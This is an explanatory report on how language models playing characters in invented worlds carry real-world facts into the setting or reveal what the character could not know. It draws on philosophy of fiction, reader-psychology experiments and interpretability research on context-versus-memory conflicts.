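# Knowledge hallucination in fictional role-play: how models carry real-world facts into invented settings and how to prevent it

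## How a model plays a character in an invented world, and what can go wrong

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play characters from invented worlds in games, chat apps and interactive stories. Knowledge hallucination occurs when such a character says something that is false in its setting (the invented world, with its own facts and rules) or that it has no way of knowing. The statement is often true in reality, as when a medieval knight correctly explains photosynthesis.

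### From text prediction to a character

A language model estimates what text comes next. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write this as a probability distribution P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the chance of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given all the tokens so far. To produce a reply, the software repeatedly draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

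Developers build such a model in two phases. In pre-training, they adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, until it predicts a vast body of text well, including novels, screenplays and forum threads. Predicting the next line of a story requires some representation of what its characters want and believe. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a pre-trained model is therefore rather like an author who can voice many characters. In post-training, developers reinforce helpful and accurate replies, which on this account refines one character in particular, the Assistant that most users meet. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how complete the account is. If it is roughly right, anyone who asks for a ferrywoman is asking for a different character from the Assistant, which developers have trained extensively to answer factual questions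 correctly.

To create the ferrywoman, a user or game developer puts a character sheet and a description of the setting before the conversation, perhaps with some sample dialogue. The model then continues the text as someone who fits the description might. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improvising actor, because its role is not fully fixed in advance. They give the example of twenty questions, in which a chatbot "thinks of" an object, answers questions about it and finally names it. If the player regenerates the last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Likewise, facts missing from the character sheet, such as whether the ferrywoman has a brother, are not fixed until the model generates them.

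The rest of this report uses four terms. Stored knowledge, which papers call parametric knowledge, is what a model learned in training and holds in its weights. The context is the text the model receives when it answers, including the instructions, the setting description and the conversation so far. Models can pick up new information from the context without any change to their weights. The survey *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts this ability among the foundations of role-play. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as dialogues in character. Retrieval uses a search program to find passages about the setting and add them to the context before the model answers. It doesn't change the weights, and it helps when a world's lore is too long to include whole.

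Information about a famous character is in both the model's weights and its context, so stored knowledge can help as well as cause errors. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024) disguised the prompts of a role-play system running on GPT-3.5 so that the model could make less use of what it had learned about the stories. The share of factual claims in its replies that were correct fell from 72% to 56%. The model has no stored knowledge of a newly invented character, whose world exists only in the context, but its weights still contain everything it learned about reality.

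### Tamsin's ferry

Tamsin is a ferrywoman in a world where iron floats on water and there is no moon. Her description includes those two rules but nothing about sleep.

A passenger asks what became of the iron bar that slid off the deck. "Sank like a stone," says Tamsin. "It's on the bottom by now." Her reply is a direct contradiction, which means it denies a stated rule of the setting. This is the easiest error to catch because a checker only has to compare the reply with the rule.

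Now suppose Tamsin gets the rule right. She says, "Iron floats, of course it does," and a moment later, "Hold tight while I drop the iron anchor." An anchor that floats will not hold a boat, so she has contradicted something that follows from the rule, which makes this a missed consequence. The description does not mention anchors, so comparing her lines with it will not expose the mistake. Finding it requires reasoning from floating iron to useless anchors, and perhaps on to what ferries in that world would use instead.

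An outside reference is a reply that shows knowledge of a person, thing or event from another world or from a later time. If the passenger brings up Einstein and Tamsin says, "The relativity man? Clever fellow," that is an outside reference, because Einstein never lived in her world. So is "Next year's flood will carry off the east landing." Even if the author has planned the flood and put it in the notes that the model receives, Tamsin can't know about it yet.

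The fourth error is a breach of perspective, in which a character reveals something that is true in her world but that she has no way of knowing. For example, two merchants at the stern agree, out of Tamsin's hearing, to hide some silver in a flour barrel. The game records everything that happens aboard and passes the whole record to the model. When the passenger asks what the two were discussing, Tamsin answers, "Silver. They mean to put it in a flour barrel." The information came from the record in the model's context, not from its stored knowledge.

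Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, measured how often models do this. Each of 480 scenes had a twin that differed only in the hidden fact, which consisted of an object and a place. A character that is guessing will name the twin's fact about as often as its own, so Zhang subtracted the rate for the twin's fact from the rate for the scene's own fact. Across 11 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), the difference was 72 percentage points for speech that the scene marked as inaudible and 67 points for speech in a language the character did not understand. Gemma-4-31B's character summed up a conversation it could not hear as "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer." Out of character, most of the models could correctly state what the character could perceive. Larger models were not safer, and within the Qwen3.5 family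 the difference for foreign speech grew from 14 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 83 points at 9 billion.

Most of the commercial models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point in the main conditions, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below 10. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, at 36 points in its worst condition. Zhang tested only short scenes with a single secret in each, not the long scenes with many characters that a real game would have.

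Asked what she does after the last crossing, Tamsin replies, "Go home and sleep. I'm up again at dawn." Her description doesn't mention sleep, but she is a human being, and nothing in her world overrides the fact that human beings generally sleep at night. Her answer is a legitimate carry-over, a real-world fact that rightly holds in the setting. Philosophers have competing theories of truth in fiction about exactly which facts carry over, but any usable character depends on thousands of them, such as that ropes fray and wet wood is slippery. Stored knowledge supplied both Tamsin's night's sleep and the sinking bar. A remedy that shut it out altogether would leave her with almost nothing to say.

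### Ordinary hallucination and lapses of voice

In ordinary hallucination a model invents something false about reality, such as a court case that never took place. Tamsin's iron bar is the reverse, since iron bars do sink in reality. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that covers both. An evaluator first chooses a reference world W, which fixes what is true, and a conflict policy P, which fixes which source wins when two disagree. Each claim in the reply is then true, false or unknown, and the reply contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In the paper's example, a model reads a passage giving Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street and then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, but someone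 who works on general question answering would not.

For Tamsin, W is her own world, and the policy is that the description of that world overrides the model's stored knowledge. "The bar sank" is then false. The claim about her sleeping habits is at worst unknown, and the definition does not count unknown claims as errors. The silver in the flour barrel is harder to catch because the claim is true in W, so an evaluator must also judge the reply's implication that Tamsin heard the merchants. Liu and colleagues include a "view function" for the part of the world that the model can see, but in role-play the model often sees more than the character does. The relevant limit is the character's knowledge boundary, which separates what she could know from what she could not. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, a test of role-play across five cultural regions, stress that a model may hold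 a fact that its character should not have. Improving the model's knowledge of the real world is a sensible response to invented court cases, but it does not correct Tamsin's errors.

Lapses of voice and personality are different from errors of fact. If Tamsin says "Great question! Iron is highly buoyant," she has the facts of her world right but sounds like a help desk. *Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with the Sherlock Holmes stories. If Inspector Lestrade confirms a deduction that Holmes made at Baker Street while Lestrade was elsewhere, that is "Factual Overreach", even though the deduction is correct. A Holmes who is always the cold reasoner, and never the excited experimenter whom Watson first meets, shows "Stylistic Monotony". *ArcANE* (2026), a test of whether characters behave as they should at a given point in their story, describes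 agents that gradually lose their persona during a conversation and become generic, even though the context is intact. Factual and stylistic failures can occur together, but a fluent ferrywoman's dialect is no evidence that Tamsin has the facts about the anchor right, and a test that gives one overall mark for "staying in character" will not distinguish the two.

### The term "character hallucination"

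Researchers use a wider term, character hallucination, for any reply that does not fit the assigned character, including errors of knowledge. The term goes back to *Character-LLM*, in which Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained separate models to play Beethoven, Cleopatra, Julius Caesar and others. They worried that a language model has far more knowledge than any one person, and that the extra knowledge would show in its replies. For example, a character from ancient Rome who is asked for Python code should be confused by the request instead of writing the code.

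Later researchers tested knowledge closer to the character's own world than a programming language is to a Roman's. In *TimeChara*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024) took 14 characters from four series of novels, fixed each at a particular moment, and asked about events from the same story, a setup they named "point-in-time" role-play. In their leading example, Harry Potter in his fifth year at school mentions his marriage to Ginny Weasley, which is years away. They also asked characters about past events at which they were absent. Hermione, for example, did not see Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak at Christmas in her first year, but Ron did. A model that has her describe the moment as a witness breaches her perspective, though in this case the knowledge comes from the model's memory of the books.

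In the same year, Sadeq and colleagues divided role-play hallucinations into "cross-universe" and "temporal" ones. In a cross-universe hallucination, Anakin Skywalker of *Star Wars* might reminisce about his friendship with Spock of *Star Trek*. In a temporal one, a first-year Harry Potter might talk about producing the Patronus charm, which he learns later. Han and colleagues still use both labels, but they use "temporal" for errors in which a historical figure knows about modern concepts. The two groups' temporal scores are not comparable because their tests are rather different.

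Both labels describe outside references. Neither applies to Tamsin's floating anchor, because the tests cover people, things and events but not the laws of nature. A model could do well on all of them and still describe the iron bar as sinking in a world where iron floats.

### Where the failure matters

Games are the obvious example. *Where Winds Meet*, a martial-arts game set in Song-dynasty China, lets players talk freely with chatbot-run characters. PC Gamer describes a player who asked one of them what to cook with ketchup and potatoes. The character suggested deep-frying the potatoes but said ketchup was not available, because "Tomatoes weren't known in China back then." This is historically correct, but in role-play it is an outside reference, since a man of the Song dynasty has never heard of tomatoes and would not call his own time "back then". In other games, such errors can damage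 more than the atmosphere. Zhang mentions deduction and stealth games, where the play depends on who knows what, and a character who repeats a conversation he never heard gives away the solution.

Character.AI, one of the largest character chat services, had over 25 million monthly users and more than 18 million characters, according to a May 2025 report cited in *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026). Most knowledge slips in character chat probably do little more than break the mood. In chat and interactive fiction based on existing stories, they can also spoil the plot, which is one reason Ahn and colleagues give for fixing a character at a point in time.

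In simulations, knowledge hallucination damages the results. *Generative Agents* (2023) used ChatGPT to run a small town of simulated people. One resident, Yuriko, had a neighbour called Adam Smith, and she said he had written *Wealth of Nations*, which is by the eighteenth-century economist. The shared name alone was enough to cause the error. An experimenter who wants to see how news spreads through such a town has to be sure that each resident knows only what somebody told them, or the experiment will measure the model's memory.

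Training exercises have the same need, because ignorance is often part of the role. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (2023) includes a tutoring dialogue in which one model plays a student "who does not know Italian" and another model teaches it to translate a sentence. The model playing the student may well be able to translate the sentence already. If it uses that knowledge to answer, the teaching will appear to have worked even though the student learned nothing from it.

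## Which real-world facts hold in a fictional world

No description could list everything that might come up in an hour's conversation with a passenger, so Tamsin has to take most of her facts from the real world. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about which real-world facts carry over into a story. Their favourite example is Sherlock Holmes, who has a liver although Conan Doyle never mentions it.

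A workable theory of what is true in a story has to filter the facts about the real world before adding them to the text and drawing logical conclusions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, some of those facts contradict the story. In reality, for example, no famous detective called Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street. Likewise, adding "iron sinks" to Tamsin's "iron floats" creates a contradiction, from which anything follows.

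### Lewis's two analyses

David Lewis (1978), in *Truth in Fiction*, built the filter out of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. He ranked them by how much they differ from one another. A storyteller, on his view, pretends to report known facts. So consider all the worlds in which somebody tells the same story and really is reporting known facts, and call these the F-worlds of a story F. Lewis offered two definitions:

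- Analysis 1: a claim is true in F if and only if some F-world where the claim holds differs less, on balance, from the actual world than every F-world where it fails.
- Analysis 2: a claim is true in F if and only if, for each "collective belief world" of the community that F came from, some F-world where the claim holds differs less from that belief world than every F-world where it fails.

A collective belief world is a world where all the community's overt beliefs are true. A belief is overt when nearly everyone holds it, nearly everyone thinks that nearly everyone holds it, and so on.

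If F is Tamsin's description, then it is true in F that she sleeps at night, because a world that matches F and in which she sleeps is closer to ours than any in which she is a human who never sleeps. But some worlds that match F and in which she has a brother are as close to ours as any in which she doesn't, so neither "Tamsin has a brother" nor "Tamsin has no brother" is true in F.

If Tamsin's author is writing today, Tamsin sleeps and her ropes fray under both analyses. The analyses can differ on facts that few people know. Suppose a passenger asks about the tide. In reality the Sun also raises tides, though smaller ones than the Moon does. So under Analysis 1, Tamsin's moonless sea has small tides that come at about the same hours every day. But if nearly everyone in the author's community openly believes that only the Moon causes tides, then under Analysis 2 the sea has none.

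### Walton's principles and Ryan's

Kendall Walton, in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), compared reading a novel to a children's game in which tree stumps count as bears. A claim is true in the fiction if players of the game are supposed to imagine it. Some of these truths, called primary truths, are evident in the work itself. Walton considered two principles for deriving the rest. Under the Reality Principle, a claim is true in the fiction if and only if it would be true if all the primary truths were true. Under the Mutual Belief Principle, a claim is true in the fiction if and only if people in the society that produced the work mutually and openly believed that it would be true in that case.

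These closely resemble Lewis's analyses, and Tamsin gets the same two answers about the tide. But Walton's avoid a problem with Lewis's definitions, which imply that in every story somebody is telling that story as known fact. The philosopher Alex Byrne objected that this is absurd for a story about a world with no intelligent life. It is also a little absurd for a character sheet, since nobody in Tamsin's world is reading hers aloud.

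The literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan's principle of minimal departure is a similar idea. It holds that readers imagine a fictional world as close as possible to the actual one and make only the changes the text requires. The reference article *Possible Worlds* gives the example of a winged horse, which readers picture as an ordinary horse except for its wings. Likewise, Tamsin's iron floats, but it still rusts, and a smith can still hammer it into a hinge.

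In *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds*, Stacie Friend (2017) defends a variant she calls the Reality Assumption, under which everything really true is also true in the fiction unless the work excludes it. The assumption gives readers real facts to reason with, whatever rule of inference they use, whereas Walton's principles are rules for working out what follows from the text. This difference matters a good deal once a story changes a law of nature.

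### Facts that no author had in mind

If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at Austerlitz, then by Analysis 1 he also did in the Holmes stories. Walton called such facts clutter. *Common Belief and Make-Believe* (Semeijn, 2025) repeats Walton's example of "Goldilocks and the Three Bears", in which, by the Reality Principle, Hillary and Tenzing were the first to climb Everest and Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon. Tamsin's description rules out the moon landing, because her world has no moon, but it doesn't rule out the Everest climb.

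Friend accepts that a fiction can include many irrelevant real-world facts. On her account, a fiction invites us to imagine a claim if we would have to choose it over its denial, were the question to arise and we were forced to choose. Readers of Voltaire's *Candide* don't need to think about the Higgs boson, but a reader who insisted that it did not exist in Candide's world would be turning the book into science fiction. This account is convincing for *Candide*, which takes place on Earth, but less helpful for Tamsin. A passenger can ask about Everest at any moment, and "yes, Hillary climbed it" would be an outside reference. Friend does allow genre to exclude real facts, but in an invented world it would have to exclude a great many.

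Little-known facts can also spoil a plot. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a viper killed the victim by climbing down a bell rope. The zoologist Carl Gans pointed out that vipers cannot climb ropes. Under Analysis 1, either the snake arrived some other way or Holmes failed to solve the case, and most readers will accept neither. Under Analysis 2, Holmes can still be right, because Conan Doyle's public had no shared belief about vipers and ropes. Semeijn also discusses Walton's example of a tale about bold mariners, told in a society that believes the earth is flat. If the earth in the tale is round, the mariners were never in danger of sailing off the edge, which spoils the adventure.

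Relying on shared belief also has problems. Victorian England was overtly theistic, so under Analysis 2 God exists in every Victorian novel that doesn't address the matter. By the same reasoning, women are inferior to men in many old books that don't address that question. Friend adds that shared beliefs leave large gaps. A reader who wants to know more about the Tudor events behind Hilary Mantel's *Wolf Hall* should look up what happened, because polling the public would reveal little.

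Lewis did not choose between his analyses. Walton suspected that the Mutual Belief Principle usually gives the better answer when the two principles conflict, except perhaps on moral questions, and concluded that both are rules of thumb. His view seems about right for a game character. When a plot depends on the writer's mistake about snakes, the character should go along with the plot, even if the model could give the correct fact.

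### Dragons, and settings that contradict themselves

Suppose Tamsin's author adds one line, "A dragon nests above the north landing." Most readers will assume that the dragon breathes fire. Analysis 1 and the Reality Principle wrongly imply that it doesn't, because a world with a fireless dragon is closer to ours. Zombies raise the same problem. In traditional stories they stumble rather than run, but no real-world fact or shared belief about the real world determines how the undead walk.

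Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, answered that audiences combine what they learn in make-believe from many storytellers, just as students of history combine sources. In the closest worlds where all our dragon stories are honest history, a dragon called Scrulch breathes fire, even if Scrulch's own tale never mentions it. It is hard to decide which stories belong together. Lewis also combined Conan Doyle, Agatha Christie and the newspapers, and concluded that Holmes could arguably have solved the A.B.C. murders sooner than Poirot did and wouldn't have needed tapes to catch Nixon. But a Holmes who mentioned Nixon in conversation would be making an outside reference. Tamsin's dragon can breathe fire because dragons in other stories do, without Tamsin having heard of any of those dragons.

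Long settings with several writers tend to contradict themselves. Conan Doyle did so alone, placing Dr Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another. No possible world contains such a story told as known fact, and under Lewis's original definition every claim whatever is then true in it. He tried two repairs, both of which divide the story into consistent versions or fragments:

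- Intersection counts a claim as true only if it is true in all of them. Watson has a wound, but its location is not a fact of the stories.
- Union counts a claim as true if it is true in at least one. The wound is in his shoulder, and it is in his leg, but it is never true that he has wounds in both.

Lewis first proposed intersection but later came to favour union, because intersection discards things the author explicitly wrote. If one page of Tamsin's notes sets the fare at two coins and another makes the crossing free, union keeps both statements. This is faithful to the notes but doesn't settle whether Tamsin should accept a passenger's two coins. Tamsin has to accept or refuse them, and do the same next time, so someone must choose between the two fares, preferably the author.

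Some stories contradict themselves on purpose, such as Graham Priest's tale of a box that is both empty and not empty. Lewis doubted that anything useful could be said about truth in these stories. Others disagree, including Badura and Berto, whose *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision* extends Analysis 2 with impossible worlds to cover them. A story with floating iron doesn't need this extension, because floating iron breaks a law of physics, not logic.

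### How far a changed law reaches

Real iron sinks because it is nearly eight times as dense as water. Perhaps Tamsin's iron is much lighter, in which case a sword would weigh less and a planet with an iron core would have weaker gravity. Or perhaps water in her world exerts some extra upward force on iron, which might affect blood, since blood is mostly water and carries oxygen on iron atoms. If we trace the consequences far enough, either explanation makes it doubtful that Tamsin could be alive. Analysis 1 is little help, because Lewis's phrase "on balance" does not specify how to weigh one unexplained exception against a tidy new physics that changes everything. The Reality Principle has the same problem, since it also requires us to work out what would be true if iron floated.

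Friend makes this objection with *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which the earth is a supercomputer commissioned by intelligent mice and a spaceship passes through every point in every universe at once. If all that were true, we couldn't know what human psychology would be like. Yet readers explain the hero's bewilderment in the ordinary way, and the book would make no sense if they didn't. Friend answers that rejections of reality are local. Readers give up the facts about planets and space travel that the novel contradicts, but keep the facts about people because nothing requires them to give those up. The same reasoning lets readers assume that Tamsin has blood.

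But local rejection can keep too many real-world facts. If we reject only "iron sinks", we still accept "ferries carry iron anchors", even though an anchor that floats would be useless. Friend leaves such inferences to other principles, but Lewis, Walton and Ryan don't supply one that sensibly limits how far the inferences should go.

People seem to sense how far a fictional event departs from reality. *Judgments of effort for magical violations of intuitive physics* observes that even Superman needs more effort to leap a tall building than an ant-hill. It also cites an experiment in which Shtulman and Morgan asked people to judge the difficulty of spells supposedly from the Harry Potter curriculum. The participants treated impossibility as a matter of degree. Shtulman and Morgan argued that when a spell breaks a central causal principle, people fall back on subsidiary ones.

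Walton called questions beyond the sensible distance "silly questions". One of his examples is how Othello manages to speak superb verse in such distress. The question about Tamsin's haemoglobin is silly in the same sense, but the one about her anchor is not, because she would have found out about it on her first day at work. This suggests following the consequences of a changed law as far as the people of the setting would encounter them in daily life, and further only where the author has done so. For example, the haemoglobin question would no longer be silly if the plot depended on a physician's discovery about iron in the blood.

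### What readers import

Friend describes an experiment that the psychologists Deena Weisberg and Joshua Goodstein published in 2009 as "What Belongs in a Fictional World?" Participants read three short stories, ranging from wholly realistic to very unrealistic, and judged whether a series of real-world truths held in each story's world. These truths had no bearing on the plots. They came from mathematics ("2+2=4"), science ("People have hearts"), social convention ("It is rude to pick one's nose") and contingent fact (Washington, D.C., is the capital of the United States).

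In the realistic story, participants accepted about three quarters of the mathematical and scientific truths. In the less realistic stories, they accepted mathematical truths at the same rate but only around half of the scientific ones. Even in the least realistic story, they accepted over a quarter of the social conventions. Overall, participants were more willing to accept a fact as true in a story when the story was more realistic and the fact was less contingent.

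So readers carry some real-world facts into a story but not all of them, and which ones they carry depends on both the kind of fact and the kind of story. The absolute figures are less reliable than this overall pattern. People who rejected a quarter of the mathematical truths in a realistic story probably didn't think that arithmetic failed there. Some may have been judging whether the statement was part of the story, which is a different question, as Friend points out in another context.

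Salomon-Amend and Rips (2023) later extended the question with a different design in *How Do We Regard Fictional People?* They asked 51 adults whether real people belong in novels that never mention them, using *Jane Eyre*, *The Great Gatsby*, *Breakfast at Tiffany's* and the Holmes stories. Participants were more willing to put Queen Victoria in Jane Eyre's world than Jane Eyre in Queen Victoria's. They were also more willing to bring a real person and a character together if the two shared a time and place. In a follow-up, 40 other people imagined themselves inside the novels and listed people and places they would know about. Of the 699 usable answers, 35% were classed as real, including Charles Dickens and the grounds of Buckingham Palace.

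These results concern realistic novels. Salomon-Amend and Rips avoided fantasy and science fiction because they expected readers of those genres to be less likely to assume that real people exist in the story. Their findings support writing a Victorian character who has heard of Dickens, but they don't justify putting Dickens on Tamsin's ferry.

Weisberg and Hopkins (2020), in *Preschoolers' extension and export of information from realistic and fantastical stories*, read 192 preschoolers a story in which a cat said "meow", spoke English or said "chit chit", depending on the version. The children in the first of their two studies then predicted what another cat, a mouse and a frog would say. Their answers depended on the kind of fact but generally not on whether the story was realistic or fantastical, and 93 adults answered similarly. Weisberg and Hopkins concluded that children expect stories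 to stay internally consistent. In an earlier experiment, though, preschoolers preferred ordinary events even when continuing a story about a flying character. Weisberg and Hopkins suggest that children can infer that a second cat talks if the first one does, but not that a world with a flying boy might also have a purple road.

Adults find the longer steps hard too. Friend reports that Graesser and colleagues (1998) had people read chapters of Alan Lightman's *Einstein's Dreams*, in which time runs backwards, in a circle or not at all. Most readers could judge inferences that fitted ordinary time, but only those with literary training had any success with inferences that depended on the altered time. Readers with little training did no better than chance on these. People, like models, evidently miss some consequences of a fictional premise, so an author who wants a character to get them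 right may have to spell some of them out.

### A working rule

The simplest policy, letting a character use only what is in the description, is too strict. Under it, Tamsin could never mention being tired, or even work out the consequences of her own rules. She can conclude that floating iron makes anchors useless only if she knows the real-world fact that an anchor has to reach the bottom to hold a boat, which her description does not contain.

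The opposite policy, to use real-world facts unless told otherwise, is too loose. Tamsin would know about Everest, Einstein and ketchup because her author didn't think to forbid them. Her dragon couldn't breathe fire, since no real animal does, and Sherlock Holmes would be wrong about the speckled band, since his solution relies on a snake behaving unrealistically.

Friend's test for what a fiction invites us to imagine suggests a better way to sort the facts. A fact is required if, once the question comes up, denying it would be an error. It is forbidden if affirming it would be an error. If neither would be, it is left to the author. To sort a candidate fact, go through these steps in order and stop at the first that applies:

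1. If the description states the fact, it is required, and if the description denies it, it is forbidden. Iron floats. Where two passages conflict, the author must choose.
2. If the people of the setting would discover from everyday experience that the fact follows from a stated rule, it is required. If they would discover that a stated rule excludes it, it is forbidden. Iron anchors do not hold boats, and nobody steers by moonlight.
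3. If the fact concerns a particular person, place, event, work or invention of the real world, it is forbidden unless the description or the chosen period brings it in. Everest is out. In a story set in Victorian London, Dickens is in.
4. If it is a general fact about bodies, minds, materials or weather, or a truth of arithmetic, it is required. People sleep, wet wood is slippery and two coins and two coins make four.
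5. Anything else is left to the author. This includes the fare, table manners, whether the dragon breathes fire and whether Tamsin has a brother.

Genre and reality can still suggest defaults at the fifth step, so a fire-breathing dragon is a better guess than a fireless one. But a character cannot leave a question open as a critic can. The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff held that there is no fact about how many children Lady Macbeth had, because Shakespeare's text does not give a number. Ryan, in *Possible Worlds and Cognition*, replies that this is right only from outside the fiction. A reader who imagines being inside it assumes Lady Macbeth had a definite number of children, but does not know what it was. Tamsin is inside her world and would know whether she has a brother. If the author has not decided, the model must either invent an answer or have her avoid the question. Any answer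 it invents should be added to the description so that she stays consistent.

People will disagree about how the third and fourth steps apply in some cases. Coffee is a material, but it is also a particular plant with a history, and the sandwich is named after an English earl. A strict author might ban both, though most players probably wouldn't notice them. The author can settle such cases with a short list of what the setting has and lacks.

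The rule determines which facts hold in the setting, but not which ones a character may state. Water is H₂O in Tamsin's world because nothing there overrides it, so Tamsin would be wrong to deny it. But she is a ferrywoman who has never met a chemist, so the fact lies beyond her knowledge boundary and she should not bring it up.

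## Why stored knowledge overrides the setting

When Tamsin said that the iron bar sank, the rule that iron floats was in the model's context. But the model's stored knowledge also affects every word it generates, and here that knowledge had more effect than the rule.

### How a model completes "the iron bar hit the water and..."

The model first turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, about 30 of them in a small modern model. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, using components called attention heads that can each draw on different tokens. The MLP block (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's list separately, and researchers have traced much of the recall of stored facts to it. Both blocks add their output to the list:

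xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here xˡ is the list after layer l, and aˡ and mˡ are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP blocks. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token, "and", into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The relative chance of two words depends only on the difference between their logits z:

P(sank) / P(floated) = e^(z_sank − z_floated)

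In training text, iron that falls into water nearly always sinks. Suppose, for illustration, that without any description of the setting the logit of "sank" is 4 higher than that of "floated", which makes "sank" about 55 times as likely. The author then adds "Iron floats on water" to the context. Attention heads can carry that information forward to "and", where it raises the logit of "floated" or lowers that of "sank". If this shifts the difference by 3 toward "floated", "sank" is still nearly three times as likely, but a shift of 7 makes "floated" about 20 times as likely.

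Even then, software that draws tokens at random will choose "sank" about once for every 20 times it chooses "floated", and a long conversation gives it many chances to do so. Developers can prevent these occasional slips by making the software always take the most likely token, but then Tamsin will get it wrong every time "sank" is more likely than "floated".

The floating anchor is a harder case because the description contains no sentence about anchors for the attention heads to draw on. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) explains that such cases require a model to override one stored fact while still retrieving another. In the paper's example, a model is asked which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. It has to override the fact that Paris is in France but still retrieve the fact that the tower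 is in Paris. Likewise, Tamsin's model has to override "iron sinks" but still retrieve "an anchor must reach the bottom". A model fails at the override if it relies too much on its stored knowledge, and at the retrieval if it relies too much on the context.

### Where the two sources compete

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, traced this competition through GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, and checked the results on the larger Pythia-6.9B. They used 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model completed every sentence correctly without the redefinition. When the redefinition was included, GPT-2 ranked the supplied word ("Google") above the stored one ("Apple") in 96% of cases, and Pythia did so in about 70%.

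To see what happened in between, Ortu and colleagues applied the model's final conversion step to the lists at earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens. In the early layers, the information about Apple was at the token "iPhone" and the information about Google was at the token "Google". Attention blocks later brought both to the last token of the prompt, where the supplied word, "Google", began to score higher than "Apple" after the fifth layer.

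Two of GPT-2's 144 attention heads accounted for about 70% of everything in the network that favoured "Apple", the stored fact, over "Google". Unexpectedly, these heads used the word "Google" in the prompt to lower that word's score, and did little to raise the score of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the heads' attention to "Google" by five, the stored fact won half the time. Tamsin's bar may therefore sink partly because the network lowers the score of the word that the rule supplies.

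It is unclear whether such heads respond to falsehood at all. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) suggests that they may suppress words that conflict with stored knowledge, or may suppress copying from the prompt in general, in which case they would also work against true statements. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main findings, but found that heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B and that the results were skewed because, in some categories of prompt, the subject of the sentence gave away the correct answer.

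*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) distinguishes "memory heads", which recall stored facts, from "context heads", which bring in information from the prompt, and places both in the later layers. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that a single head can do both. According to a summary of that work in *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), some heads even switch roles when the conflict between stored facts and the prompt changes slightly. Altering one head may therefore not reliably make the model favour either source.

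*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, still finds that a few heads matter a great deal. The researchers gave three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters false statements about sports, capitals, languages and company headquarters. Suppressing the five most influential context heads reduced the share of prompts on which the model followed the false statement by 31 percentage points in Llama, 41 in Qwen and 83 in Gemma. Suppressing five randomly chosen late heads changed almost nothing, and suppressing the top five memory heads raised the share by only 4 to 25 points. Most of the important heads were in the second half of the network. Fouilhé and colleagues likewise found, using the logit lens on four other model families, that the two answers separate clearly only there.

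These experiments used small models and answers of a word or two, and none changed a law of nature. A ferrywoman's anecdote is far less constrained. The experiments make it likely that "sank" and "floated" compete in the later layers, but they don't show which attention heads would determine the outcome in a large commercial model.

Even deep in a role, a model may still represent iron as something that sinks. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to distinguish true statements from false ones. They then had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical personas, including Darwin, who would have believed that light travels through an invisible aether. Fine-tuning on 300 examples per persona made the model convincing in the role, but it moved the persona's false beliefs only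 0.05 towards true on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. When the experimenters replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," the model defended those beliefs just 14% of the time, and it often backed down while staying in character.

A more intensive method, Open Character Training, raised that figure to 62% and moved the internal scores somewhat further. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. But if the result carries over to invented worlds, a model that plays Tamsin well still represents iron as sinking, which can affect her next sentence even if she got the earlier ones right.

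### What makes the description more or less effective

Experiments have produced very different results depending on how they present a false fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts two well-known cases. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept to their stored answer about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to details in the swapped-name passages that still fit the original name. A setting description can easily have the same flaw. If Tamsin's notes state that iron floats but also mention divers who collect nails from the riverbed, the second detail supports the real-world answer that iron sinks, which is wrong in the setting.

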